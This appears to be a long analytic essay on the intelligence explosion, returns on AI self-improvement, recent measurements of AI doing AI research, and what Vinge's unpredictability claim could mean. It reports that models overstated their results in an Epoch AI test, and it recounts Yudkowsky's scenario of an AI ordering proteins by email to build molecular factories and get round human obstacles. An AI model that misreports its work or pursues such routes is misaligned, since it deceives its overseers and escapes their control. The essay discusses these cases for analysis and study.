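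Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, analyses the intelligence explosion in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind uses its thinking to become larger, faster or better designed, which lets it think more or better. His evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that brains did not become drastically harder to improve as they got better. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He adds that humans have invented farming, science and computers but have never been able to use them to get bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could improve itself in comparable ways, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours has been.

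The evolutionary record is weak evidence about engineering, since natural selection and research teams search in very different ways. It counts most against the extreme opposite view, which Yudkowsky also sketches, that problems get exponentially harder and millions of artificial von Neumanns would accomplish only slightly more than one.

He illustrates the returns with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The number rose this slowly because a few neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the pile had reached the same ratio without those late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The generation time therefore matters, as it does in Ord's analysis.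 The pile also shows that a runaway process does not need $p$ above 1, because a constant ratio greater than one gives ordinary exponential growth.

### Objections about speed, and replies

In the 1998 exchange on Vinge's idea, Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of further schooling eventually falls, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks also got harder. Hanson also pointed out that a single gain in speed or intelligence produces a single jump in output, not a lasting increase in the rate of growth.

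Yudkowsky's point about brains is a fair reply to the first examples, since neither students nor factory workers can rebuild the organ they learn with. The engineers are a harder case, but their computers did only part of the work, and the part left to people could have limited overall progress. A single jump is not enough to sustain the loop, because each jump must lead to the next. That happens if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, and Hanson's examples show that $\beta$ is above zero but not that it is larger than $\lambda$.

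In the same exchange, More objected that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it, so he saw no reason why human-level machines should quickly do better. He also objected that a superintelligence would need money, experiments, factories and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", by which he meant impressive acceleration without a sudden break.

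The usual reply to More's first objection is that cognitive scientists cannot copy themselves, edit their own brains or test a thousand variants overnight. Yudkowsky replies to the second that a rational agent looks for ways round an obstacle. He imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories which make proteins to order, some of them within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. He acknowledges that this scenario depends on many further assumptions. Chan and colleagues take an explosion seriously, but they concede much of More's point. They write that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The second objection is therefore a stronger argument against rapid change in the outside world than against a rapid rise in capability inside a data centre.

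Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take 20 years. The advocates he discusses must therefore claim that very fast growth will continue through several powers of ten, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

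His main evidence against it is that good ideas become harder to find. New drug approvals in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going.

The semiconductor figures are less damaging than they look. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over those 43 years, which is just over four doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort thus came with about five doublings of capacity, which would be ample for an explosion if chips had been able to supply the effort themselves. Effort here includes capital, and the ratio for labour alone would be lower. The loop depends both on what a fixed amount of research achieves and on how much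 research machines could supply, and Thorstad notes that falling productivity concerns only the first.

His demand for evidence that fast growth will last is harder to answer. Chalmers replies to similar doubts that it would be very surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of possible intelligence, and that seems right. But this only shows that intelligence well beyond ours is probably possible, and a civilisation might still need centuries to reach it.

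### Estimates for AI software

Researchers can estimate $r$ before any machine does all the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. Much of this work comes from the research group Epoch AI. The table gives four results that Tadepalli (2026) collects or calculates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column shows how long each doubling would take compared with the one before, using Forethought's formula, which ignores duplicated work.

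| Software | Central estimate of $r$ | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Language models, mainly efficiency of training | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| AI systems, mainly efficiency of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |

Three of the four central estimates are above 1, but three of the four ranges include values on both sides of it.

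Chan and colleagues used such numbers to calculate how fast software would improve if AI systems took over all the research. They averaged estimates for three fields and got $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which makes $p$ about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

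However, a $\lambda$ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume that researchers get in each other's way. If $\lambda$ is set to 1 and the ratio $r$ is kept the same, the 17 months become about 23. The calculation also depends on returns staying this high while software improves more than 350-fold, which is the kind of assumption Thorstad distrusts.

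The estimates of $r$ could be too high or too low. Software improved during years when computing power was also growing very fast, and some improvements help only on large machines, so $r$ could be lower than estimated if the stock of computers were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, so $r$ could also be higher.

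Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to the standard model for another reason. The model treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could together do better AI research than the best researcher in the field. He finds this implausible and splits progress in two. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much a given amount of computing power achieves on those tasks. An explosion needs sufficient returns on both. If only efficiency improves, people remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same computers have to be spread over more and more tasks.

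In his central case the return is 3.45 for capability, which he infers from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceed the threshold of 1, though efficiency only just does. He then varied the inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49 per cent of the cases led to an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. No explosions occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth led to one.

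### Computing power and experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the computers that run automated researchers but leaves out the computers those researchers need for experiments and training. If a million automated researchers have to queue for the same machines, adding another million may achieve very little.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, or how easily one can replace the other. The result depended on how they modelled experiments. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity was near zero, so extra researchers would be of little use without proportionally more computing power. If small experiments are informative enough, labour can replace computing power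 much more easily.

Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. But better algorithms also make it possible to train a larger effective model on the same computers, and if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the number of experiments those computers can run stays the same. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments to large models with some success, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that more data is needed to settle the question.

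Training also takes time. The longest runs can last three months or more, which sets a minimum time between generations of models unless developers find a way to avoid it. They could repeatedly improve an existing model without retraining it from the start, or use more efficient methods to reach the same capability in a shorter run. Nobody knows how much time either approach could save.

Informed people still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. Chan's co-authors, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think the evidence suggests that one is a real possibility and that governments should urgently prepare for it. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he considers one credible. These positions are closer than they sound, since a person can think an explosion less likely than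 not and still want governments to prepare for it.

### Steep curves and foresight

A steep curve can still be predictable. Anyone who knows $k$ and $p$ can calculate capability at every date before the divergence, and the calculation is no harder for $p = 1.5$ than for $p = 0.5$. But steep growth magnifies the effect of uncertainty about the exponent. If $p$ could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the worked example puts capability between 1.56 and 1.78 after one year, but between 3.9 and 1,600 after 3.9 years. Forecasters who are this uncertain about $p$ could be very wrong about when a civilisation will reach a given level of capability and still be right about what it will do at that level.

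Fermi had calculated in advance at which layer of bricks his pile would become self-sustaining. Before the last adjustment, he told his colleagues that the neutron count would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about sixteen-thousandfold, and then he shut the pile down. He could predict this because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky points out that someone who had only extrapolated from the earlier readings, or added bricks to see what happened, might have killed many students.

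Nobody understands minds that well yet, and the growth model does not help, because $C$ is a single number. In most of the recent work it stands for efficiency, so a rise in $C$ means more automated researchers, not deeper thoughts. Ord says such a model describes a "labour explosion". *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) likewise separates an explosion of speed from one of intelligence, although Chalmers doubts that the boundary is easy to draw. A labour explosion could produce an immense population of what Vinge called weakly superhuman minds, whose reasoning a person could follow given enough time. Vinge's claim about unpredictability depends on how the new minds think and what they want, which $C$ does not measure.

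## Signs of a Singularity on Earth and the record of forecasts

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all put dates on the arrival of machines more capable than people. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. One miss at slightly better than even odds is weak evidence against a forecaster, but the machine is already more than 25 years late. AI systems have since settled famous open problems in mathematics, but Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity, and no machine had done so by December 2026.

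Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a magazine version of his NASA talk, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a date range, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 is still four years away. So far he has been right only about the easier part of the forecast, that it would not happen before 2005.

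Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, refers to something much larger than the Singularity as this report uses the term. He expects machine intelligence by then to be about a billion times greater than all human intelligence today. His date for recreating the powers of the human brain, 2029, is closer to what Vinge had in mind and falls within the range of dates Vinge gave.

### The signs Vinge named

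Vinge also described what people should see on the way, which lets them check his forecast before the deadline. He named the first two of these signs in 1993 and the others in his 1998 replies to critics:

- Automation takes over work at higher and higher levels, leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite.
- Technological unemployment becomes real and lasting. Jobs that merely move to new sectors do not count.
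- The most effective research organisations no longer suffer crippling shortages of skilled people.
- Engineers build very large systems by "biological" methods, whose results they cannot fully determine in advance, and give up on specifying every part.

Vinge also described what would happen if the Singularity was not coming. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further, and large software projects would keep failing. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of hardware power brings the same fixed improvement. He did not assert that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had given "effectiveness" no quantitative meaning, so nobody can test it as it stands. The hardware prediction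 is easier to check. Moore's law continued well past the early 2000s, which counts against the pessimistic outcome. This does not show that machines had taken over the design work, however, since Thorstad's figures show that chip makers kept Moore's law going with far more research effort.

Biological methods are the sign that has appeared most clearly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers do not design modern AI from scratch but mostly harness the intelligence that comes out of a "much simpler and less interpretable process", in which they train a model to predict a very large body of data. In 1998 Vinge guessed that the most powerful systems might fit a biological description in ten or fifteen years, which he called a more than usually errant speculation. The guess was good, but its success mainly shows that engineers found a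 way round the complexity that worried him, and a method can do that without producing superhuman minds.

Automation has also gone far beyond the symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design programs that Vinge mentioned in 1993, though it does not yet cover the whole of a professional job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its own capabilities index.

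The evidence on unemployment is weaker. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came mostly from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

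The larger figure depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The timing is also a problem, because the decline began in April 2023, and even two years later the best AI agents could reliably finish only quite short tasks. Most importantly, total employment rose by about 3.7 million over the period. That looks more like work moving between sectors, which Vinge explicitly excluded, than a general loss of work. A lasting fall in hiring could still become what he described, but a few years of data from one country cannot establish that.

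### AI systems doing AI research

Vinge's remaining sign, an end to shortages of skilled researchers, matters most in AI research, because progress there feeds back into the supply of researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave a first count. By mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'.

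Hours are a poor measure of output, and people still directed much of the work. They intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They also set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

In November OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The shortage has therefore eased for only some kinds of work, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

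METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. It gives the same tasks to skilled people and to models, and rates each task by how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The longest horizon of any model was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and the test tasks all had answers that the testers could check.

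METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while designs by models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

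In the most direct test of invention, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could find a new training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never encountered. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars of computer time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better, but they had already encountered the method, so their results are not evidence of invention. The test covered only one method, and the same models might have done better on another.

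A study inside Anthropic suggests that AI contributes more to important research than these results might imply. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave investigators access to internal metrics, forecasts and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the main finding that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

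Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted material. Capability grows through better software and through more computing power. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, one unit each a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still supplies one, software has to supply three. Software progress in turn needs both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and labour alone has increased, then

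$$\text{speed-up of software} = \sqrt{\text{speed-up of labour}}$$

and tripling software progress takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since one figure comes from a very simple model and the other from people's impressions. A controlled experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave a smaller figure for a narrower question. Researchers randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment covered a single task and did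 not compare either model with unaided work, but several such speed-ups in succession would multiply into a large total.

The weak results on invention are compatible with the fast progress at Anthropic if people still supply most of the new ideas and machines do much of the coding, testing and repair. OpenAI's findings also fit this division of labour. An intelligence explosion, however, needs machines to do all the work in the loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded from the study that full automation of AI research was nearer than he had thought, but that an explosion afterwards "could go either way", because a shortage of computers for experiments might slow it.

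### Whether foresight is getting worse

Recent AI forecasts have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. If those arguments had been right, the best models might already have had time horizons of eight hours. They did not, and he judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, and the bottom of METR's interval matches the top of Greenblatt's range.

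Some forecasts that seem to have missed are harder to judge. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best model solved about 2 per cent of them. The mathematician Terence Tao said that the hardest would probably resist AI for at least several years. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* sets this remark beside OpenAI's announcement, a little over a month after the launch, that its o3 model had solved 25 per cent. Epoch's director said that this was far better than his team had expected so soon. However, Tao was referring to the hardest problems, and a model can solve a quarter of the set without solving any of those.

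When the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. She then withdrew her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writing that it was "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, only three hours above her original forecast.

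The two numbers came from different tests, so they do not neatly vindicate the forecast. METR had switched to harder tasks, and a model's horizon depends partly on which tasks it faces. The human times are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier update, used measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a wider range than Cotra had forecast. The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

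Forecasting is difficult partly because people can't measure current models well. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars. If the models improve tenfold in a year, somebody then has to repeat the work with longer tasks.

Faster growth also makes it harder to predict what level will be reached by a given date but easier to predict when a given level will be reached, so whether foresight has deteriorated depends partly on the question. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a forecaster whose dates were a year out would get the level wrong by a factor of about 3.3. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the same error makes the level wrong by a factor of ten. However, misjudging the level required by a factor of two used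 to shift the predicted date by seven months and now shifts it by less than four.

Trends can hold longer than people expect. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Through November, growth was still about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so extending the earlier trend would have given a good forecast. The slowdown may still come in 2027.

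### The break in pretraining loss

One trend did break sharply. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its errors by its *loss*. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, the loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the other common measure, is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity.

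In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

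The steep line may reflect a company catching up rather than the beginning of an intelligence explosion. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026. It could then apply two years of ordinary human research all at once, on computers that it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, the slope is a poor guide to the years ahead. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but thinks it should be the default hypothesis until a better one is found. The fit has at most 13 points, so the loss data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

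The break also did not carry over to broader measures. METR's researchers noted in December that two indices which combine many capability tests showed no corresponding change of trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes their tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss does not capture. Capability can also rise with little change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Even a perfect forecast of loss would have missed that improvement, while the indices could have been forecast fairly well in 2026 by someone who was badly wrong about loss.

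### A miss, a hard field and a limit

Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was wrong, but other people had better information at the time. Six weeks before METR's study came out, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its published documentation for Opus 5.5, and Mowshowitz complains that people inside the laboratories had been announcing short timelines all along. The acceleration was clear only in data that included unreleased models. The loss figures were also private until Pachocki published them, so outsiders had no trend to extrapolate. In both cases, some observers could predict further ahead than others, and disclosure changed how far ahead they could predict.

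AI is also hard to forecast, even for insiders. A few companies' decisions can change the pace within months, different measures of progress give different results, and small errors in timing now produce large errors in the predicted level of capability. Economists and epidemiologists face similar difficulties, but people don't generally conclude that economies and epidemics are unknowable in principle.

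If the limit on prediction were one of principle, forecasters with full access to the data and plenty of time would do no better than outsiders, however much they learned. Nothing in the record for 2026 fits that pattern. Even an excellent record would be only weak evidence against Vinge, because these forecasts concern how capable machines will be while people still build and direct them, and his claim is about what minds more capable than people would do.

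## What unpredictable can mean

Vinge's claim can be modest or close to absolute, depending on what "unpredictable" means. In what he called the "mild form", progress only becomes less knowable. Many positions lie between this and the strong form, and comparing them requires a measure of how good a forecast is.

### Unequal probabilities

Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who took part in the 1998 exchange, read "unknowable" as "unpredictable". For him, predicting means giving unequal probabilities to different possible futures. Forecasters can do this without certainty, which they rarely have. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the American presidential election of 1996, but the information available beforehand justified a very high probability. Nielsen thought forecasts might become much less reliable once machines dominated the world, but he found it ridiculous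 to say that nobody could make useful ones.

Suppose a civilisation has four possible futures, A, B, C and D. One forecaster gives each of them 25 per cent. Another gives A 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. A *scoring rule* compares the forecasters by giving each a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they state the probabilities they really believe (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Not every plausible rule is proper. For example, if the penalty were one minus the probability given to the actual outcome, the forecaster who believes A is 70 per cent likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting those probabilities honestly, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain of A.

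The logarithmic score is proper. It gives a forecaster a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, much like a language model's loss on a single token. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the score to a 1952 paper by Good, who later described the intelligence explosion.

| Forecast | Penalty if A happens | Penalty if B, C or D happens | Average if A has a 70% chance | Average if all four are equally likely |
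|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 0.94 | 1.82 |

If A really has a 70 per cent chance, the forecaster who favours it does much better on average than one who gives all four futures equal probabilities, despite being badly wrong three times in ten. If all four futures are equally likely, the forecaster who favours A does worse. The two forecasts break even when A has a chance of about 47 per cent. Nielsen's definition therefore also needs to require that the unequal probabilities be accurate enough to do better than equal ones.

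"Better than chance" also depends on how someone divides up the possible futures. If B, C and D count as a single outcome, "not A", assigning equal probabilities gives A 50 per cent instead of 25. Weather forecasters avoid this problem by comparing their forecasts with the historical average, but nobody has such a record for civilisations after their Singularities. Another possible baseline is a forecaster who knows less, such as one who lived a century earlier.

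### Four grades of the claim

With such a measure, the claim divides into four grades, from weak to strong:

- *Reduced accuracy*: forecasts about a civilisation after its Singularity are less accurate than the forecasts people make today over the same length of time.
- *Partial unpredictability*: on some questions, no forecast is better than chance.
- *General unpredictability*: no forecast is better than chance on any question that matters.
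- *Unknowability*: people cannot obtain the knowledge that a better forecast would need, whatever they study.

Reduced accuracy has to mean lower accuracy over the same length of time because, as Hanson pointed out on the mailing list, forecasting gets harder the further ahead one looks, whatever the dates. If the Singularity makes a difference, forecasts that cross it must be harder than other forecasts of the same length. Vinge's mild form belongs at this grade, and Hanson accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to predict.

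Partial unpredictability is interesting when it covers questions that people badly want to answer. Otherwise it is trivially true, since nobody can forecast next year's lottery numbers. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that three questions would settle humanity's fate: whether superintelligences would still need to economise on power and matter, whether they would value humans, and whether, if so, they would upgrade people by force. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three, and the arguments changed every month. Someone in that position might do no better than chance on any of the questions but would still know quite a lot. For example, Yudkowsky could say that minds which needed our atoms and did not value us would kill us.

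Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, came close to claiming general unpredictability. Hanson had asked him whether a forecast about 2098 made in 1998 would be any more accurate than one made by an ancestor in 1898. Leitl answered that it essentially would not be if 2098 came after the Singularity, because one could safely exclude only what physical law forbids. Hanson replied that a forecaster does not need to exclude anything, only to give a higher probability to what turns out to be right. He listed six test questions about the ancestor's descendants in 2098, including their number, weight, lifespan and religion. He argued that if a rational person in 1998 would give different probabilities from the ancestor's, the later forecasts should be better.

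Leitl objected that words such as "death", "distance" and "religion" might no longer mean anything by then. This is a real difficulty, but a forecaster can include "the question no longer makes sense" as a possible outcome and give it a probability. Leitl's other objection, that the advantage would be of no practical use, is harder to answer. Suppose the true chances of the four futures are 26, 25, 25 and 24 per cent, and a forecaster knows this. On average, the forecast beats equal probabilities by only 0.0004 on the logarithmic score, less than a thousandth of the advantage that the 70 per cent forecast had when it was right. General unpredictability could therefore be false even if the best forecast were barely better than equal probabilities.

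The phrase "that matters" can also make the claim impossible to refute, if its defenders dismiss each question as unimportant once someone answers it. They need to say beforehand which questions matter and to whom. One obvious candidate is whether any humans survive.

If something is unknowable, people could never learn it. A record of failed forecasts cannot establish this, because the forecasters might have used poor methods or had too little data. Defenders of unknowability need an argument that no method could work. During the 1998 discussion, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge still liked the word.

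### Actions, details and experiences

A forecaster may be able to predict an outcome without being able to predict the individual actions that lead to it. Someone who posts a parcel does not know which van will carry it or which roads it will take, but can be fairly sure that it will reach the address, because the postal service has a known aim and is usually competent. Conversely, in a very close election, a pollster might correctly predict how almost every individual will vote and still not know who will win.

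Broad outcomes can also stay easy to predict when the details become impossible to predict. Damien Sullivan, who took part in the 1998 discussion, imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities". A novelist could not portray such a world, yet an economist might observe only a modest rise in national income. The economist's forecast of income could be excellent even though it didn't mention that people no longer existed.

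Predicting how a being will behave is also different from understanding what its life is like. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that aims to make the universe contain as much pleasure as possible. Someone who knew of this aim could predict some of its behaviour without being able to imagine what the pleasure felt like. He granted that posthumans might in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would prevent useful predictions. Nielsen remarked that understanding does not guarantee prediction either. A gambler may know exactly how a roulette wheel works and still lose money betting on it.

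### Finney's butterfly

In July 1998, the programmer Hal Finney wrote to the Extropians list about a popular comparison, that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects. Insects understand nothing about human society, the argument goes, so humans have no hope of understanding posthumans. Finney objected that insects probably do not understand anything at all. He thought of them as nature's robots, and they may not even be conscious. If a butterfly does not understand flowers, its failure to understand people does not show that people are especially hard to understand. A fair comparison would have to use something insects can do in place of understanding.

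Insects can act on a model of the world, even if that model consists only of inherited rules. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators, and feeds or rests when it needs to. Finney concluded that, in their own simple terms, its rules work about as well for humans as for the rest of its surroundings. A butterfly has no idea what humans are, but it avoids large animals, including us. Since some of the people who approach a butterfly do try to catch it, this prediction is good enough for its purposes. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches also have very crude models of us, and they have lived alongside us for a very long time. People might likewise reach some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

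The example shows that a creature can make useful predictions about a mind it cannot understand. An argument from incomprehensible minds to unpredictable behaviour therefore needs a further premise.

The butterfly example does not show that people would predict superhuman minds well. Natural selection shaped the butterfly's rule over millions of years of contact with large animals, and people have no such history with superhuman minds. Finney's successful insects are also a biased sample, because they exclude the species that humans have already wiped out.

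If one passer-by in a hundred wants to catch the butterfly, its rule of treating everyone as a threat is wrong 99 times out of a hundred. It is still a good rule, because a needless escape takes very little effort and capture is fatal. But the butterfly can't use it to predict that a farmer is about to plough up the meadow.

Hanson admired Finney's analysis, but another aspect of the comparison disturbed him: humans have little use for ants and usually kill them when they can. He blamed this on our inability to ask ants for things. If people could offer them a cup of syrup for clearing the dust from a chalked area, he wrote, "we'd love ants". He thought humans were better placed than ants because posthumans could at least explain what they wanted. We might still be useless to them if something else could do the work more cheaply.

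Gerhard Kessell-Haak suggested chimpanzees as a better comparison than insects, because chimpanzees have fairly complex social lives and a simple sense of self. A chimpanzee in a zoo can learn to predict its keepers much better than a butterfly can, but its future also depends on budgets and laws, which it cannot predict at all.

### Whose horizon

Something can be unpredictable to us now or unpredictable to any observer. Before Newton, nobody could calculate when a comet would return. Edmond Halley did so using Newton's theory, and astronomers now do it routinely. By contrast, on the standard understanding of quantum mechanics, no observer can predict when a particular radium atom will decay, however much they know.

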